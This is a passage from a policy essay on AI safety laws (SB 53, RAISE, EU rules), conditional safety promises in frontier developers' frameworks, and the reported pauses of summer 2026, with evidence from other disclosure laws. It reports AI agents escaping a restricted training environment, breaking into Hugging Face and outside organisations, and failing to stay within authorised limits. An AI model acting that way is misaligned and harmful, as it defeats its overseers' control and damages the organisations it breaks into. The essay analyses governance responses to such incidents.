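That judgment also suited Anthropic, because it freed the company from a burdensome promise. Williams and Freund argue that if the problem really is collective, the company should push harder for stronger regulation. In a policy paper, Anthropic has asked Congress not to override state laws unless federal law is at least as strict as the strongest measures the paper proposes. The paper mentions testing for catastrophic risk and licensing evaluators. Those duties would constrain a developer's decisions more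 than SB 53's disclosure rules.

### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Anthropic's original 2023 policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund show that the second version, in October 2024, broadened this exception. Anthropic might now lower its required protections if a rival reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections and created a serious risk for the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the total risk would then be small. If it lowered its protections, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to act.

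The 2026 policy starts with fewer promises and adds more when competitors behave well. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model similar to its own highly capable one, it will delay that model until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, Anthropic will delay its own until its protections are at least as good. Anthropic also promises to make a "significant effort" to match a competitor's better protection when the cost is comparable, but this promise doesn't require any delay.

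The promise to match careful competitors can work better than an unconditional promise. In the earlier two-developer example, a developer whose rival always tests gets 8 by skipping and 6 by testing, so it skips. If the rival tests only when it sees the developer testing, the developer gets 6 by testing and 4 by skipping, so it does better to test.

The promise works only if each company can tell whether the other is testing. Suppose the rival mistakes a skipped test for a real one 20 percent of the time, and a real test for a skipped one just as often. The developer's average payoff is then 5.2 from testing and 4.8 from skipping, so it still tests. If both error rates rise to 30 percent, the two averages swap, so it skips the test. With these payoffs, the promise works as long as the two error rates add up to less than 50 percent.

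Disclosure laws could reduce these errors, because a developer that reads a clear account of its competitor's tests is less likely to misjudge them. This may be the laws' best chance of affecting competition without setting a safety limit. Reports that each company writes in its own terms help much less.

Anthropic's promise is also difficult to trigger because it requires strong evidence about all competitors with such models. If Anthropic had four such competitors and a 70 percent chance of finding adequate evidence about each, its chance of finding it for all four would be 24 percent, assuming the chances were independent. One secretive competitor, perhaps a foreign company outside the state laws, could release Anthropic from the promise. The promise also covers only models that can greatly accelerate AI research or similar work.

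In April 2025, OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework with an exception that allows it to lower its requirements. The framework says OpenAI "may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that this line drew criticism at the time. To use the exception, OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

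The condition on overall risk is weaker than it looks when several companies apply it. Suppose a careless developer's model creates a 1 percent yearly chance of a severe attack, and four careful developers each add 0.02 percentage points, for a total of 1.08 percent. If the four then loosen their protections and each adds 0.12 points instead, each could argue that its extra 0.10 points hardly matters beside the existing 1 percent. But together they raise the total to 1.48 percent, an increase of more than a third.

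The exception seems to have stayed in place through SB 53's first eight months. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, applies the company's Preparedness Framework to a new model and links to the April 2025 announcement that contains the exception. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had announced that it was rewriting the framework. The new version will show whether OpenAI still wants its protections to depend partly on its competitors'.

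Google DeepMind took a similar position in the February 2025 version of its framework. It recommended some protections for the industry as a whole, saying they would do little for society unless all the relevant developers adopted them. It wrote that its own adoption of these protections might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Google has revised the framework since then, most recently in April 2026.

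A developer whose legal framework includes such a condition can use it without breaking either state law. The EU duty to reduce a model's systemic risk has no exception for a competitor's carelessness, though a developer could still argue that the remaining risk was acceptable.

### The pauses of summer 2026

In the summer of 2026, developers paused some of their work, which the two-developer example would not predict. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing for release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. On 31 August, Anthropic announced that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks.

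In September, after one of its agents escaped a restricted training environment, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. According to Reuters, it also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI's August changes came after the company concluded that Astra might have reached a critical level of cybersecurity ability, and after another unreleased model broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic's pause came after its models broke into outside organisations. The reported reasons for these decisions were incidents and test results, not duties under SB 53, RAISE or the EU rules.

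The cost of pausing and monitoring also makes the state laws an unlikely cause. A developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $770 million every two weeks. If a two-week pause cost it only 1 percent of that, it would lose $7.7 million, well above California's maximum fine for a single violation. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent. If OpenAI monitored all its work this way, a rival with the same chips and no such monitoring could do about 20 percent more work.

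OpenAI appears to have accepted this burden although neither state law clearly imposed it. It may have accepted it because the attack had also compromised some of its own research systems.

The EU rules are a more plausible influence, because the Commission gained its power to impose large fines on 2 August. But OpenAI had publicly accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack less than two weeks earlier, so a simple comparison of July with late August can't separate the effect of the new powers from that of the attack. OpenAI's duties under the Act had also applied for a year by then, and the company had made no comparable pause during that time.

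California's disclosure rules might have contributed indirectly. OpenAI had to describe in its framework how it would manage the risks of internal use, and its staff may have taken the subject more seriously as a result. Internal records could show this, and the state's lawsuit might make some of them public. The reasons given publicly so far concern the incidents.

These decisions also count against the simplest version of the competitive argument, which is that commercial pressure prevents all restraint. OpenAI paused even though its competitors had not promised to, and it gave up some time in a race it was trying to win. Commercial pressure may still have influenced how long the pauses lasted and what they covered, since OpenAI resumed some of its training in August and had to stop again within weeks.

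On 12 September, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that asked for three steps: outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordination among companies on the pace of development, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed with the need to pace development and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment.

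Amodei's division follows the same logic as Anthropic's revised policy. A company can admit evaluators without losing much ground, but if it slows down alone, competitors can catch up or move ahead. If SB 53 and the EU rules had already removed that disadvantage, coordinating the pace would be much less urgent. His call for coordination therefore suggests that the leading companies still face competitive pressure that the laws don't control.

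The call could also serve Anthropic's interests. A coordinated slowdown might preserve the leading companies' positions, and voicing concern about competition lets a developer present itself as responsible while it continues to compete. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg suggested in the same week that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

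Soon after Anthropic made a public commitment on evaluators, OpenAI, its closest rival, promised to match it. This is a small example of competition pushing standards up. Neither state law required the commitment, which came more than eight months after SB 53 took effect. It came from the companies' own bargaining, after a summer in which both had lost control of models during tests.

### What disclosure has changed in other industries

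Older disclosure laws give some idea of what reporting can achieve. Bommasani and colleagues supported their "trust but verify" approach with case studies from consumer products and the energy industry. Statistical studies of water suppliers, mines and restaurants measure the effect of disclosure more directly.

In 1996, Congress required American water suppliers to give customers a yearly report on water quality. Suppliers with at least 10,000 customers had to mail it. The economists Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead studied data on 517 Massachusetts suppliers from 1990 to 2003. They estimated that, among suppliers that had to mail the report, the rule cut violations of drinking water standards by 30 to 44 percent and the most serious health violations by 40 to 57 percent.

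Most households can't choose another water supplier, so embarrassment and political pressure are more likely to have made these companies improve than fear of losing customers. AI disclosure could work the same way if journalists, employees or legislators read the reports, even if few buyers do.

But the water reports, unlike AI reports, used contaminant limits that the government had already set. A violation therefore meant the same thing for every supplier, and customers didn't need to compare companies' definitions of acceptable lead.

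A 2010 US law required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission to include their safety records in their financial reports, although the same records were already public elsewhere. Hans Christensen and three co-authors compared these owners' mines with those of owners not bound by the requirement. They found that the requirement reduced safety citations by 11 percent and injuries by 13 percent. Labour productivity fell by about 0.9 percent.

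Making information more prominent can therefore change conduct, even when the information is not new. The improvement also came with slightly lower productivity at the mines, a kind of loss that a common minimum is meant to impose on every competitor. However, government inspectors issued the mines' citations, whereas AI developers summarize their own tests.

Researchers can easily credit a disclosure law with an effect that had another cause, as a study of restaurant hygiene grades shows. Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display the grades in 1998. The economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie compared the county with the rest of California and estimated that the grades had reduced hospital admissions for food poisoning by 20 percent. The result became a standard argument for disclosure.

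In 2019, Daniel Ho (later a senior adviser to Newsom's expert group) and two colleagues re-examined the question with better data. They found that a very large salmonella outbreak had struck southern California before the grades began. Illness then fell as the outbreak ended, including in nearby counties that had not changed their grading rules. Once they accounted for the outbreak, the data no longer supported the 20 percent effect.

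The Hugging Face attack creates a similar problem for anyone studying the AI laws. Developers may take more care after an alarming incident, whether or not a new enforcement power begins a few weeks later.

### Incidents, customers, lawsuits and reputation

Incidents best explain the summer's pauses, because companies paused soon after them and cited them as reasons. The framework documents of December 2025 were published just before SB 53 took effect, and incidents explain them much less well. The laws therefore seem to have had more influence on documents, and incidents more on training decisions.

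Customers could have influenced both. A bank that gives an AI agent access to its systems has a strong reason to ask whether the agent might escape its limits. If customers were the main cause, developers would probably have started with the products that businesses buy. But the summer's most expensive changes involved research models and training, which customers seldom see. A developer might still make such changes to reassure customers who had read about the attack.

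Liability is harder to rule out as a reason for OpenAI's pauses. State attorneys general wrote to the company on 4 August, two weeks before it announced its first pause. Claims for negligence or public nuisance don't depend on SB 53, and a company that continued risky training after such a warning would weaken its defence in court. California didn't sue until November, so its lawsuit can't have caused the earlier pauses, but OpenAI's lawyers may have expected a lawsuit.

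Reputation probably mattered in the other cases. Anthropic clarified its policy after public criticism, and Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in the company's commitments when it dropped the pledge. A company that markets itself as careful has more to lose from such criticism than one that nobody expected to be careful, so the pressure varies between competitors.

These explanations can also work together with the laws. A framework that SB 53 requires can become evidence in a nuisance case, and an employee can use it to show a journalist which promise the company broke. Williams and Freund also point out that many developers modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's policy, so Anthropic's rewrite of that policy may encourage them to drop similar promises, as the state laws allow.

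The effect of New York's law in January 2027 will be easier to identify than the effect of California's was in 2026, because New York requires more detail on the same ten topics. If developers add that detail to the frameworks they file in New York but leave their voluntary policies as vague as before, RAISE would be the likely cause. Illinois's audits begin at the same time, so a sudden increase in completed tests would be harder to attribute to New York's law alone.
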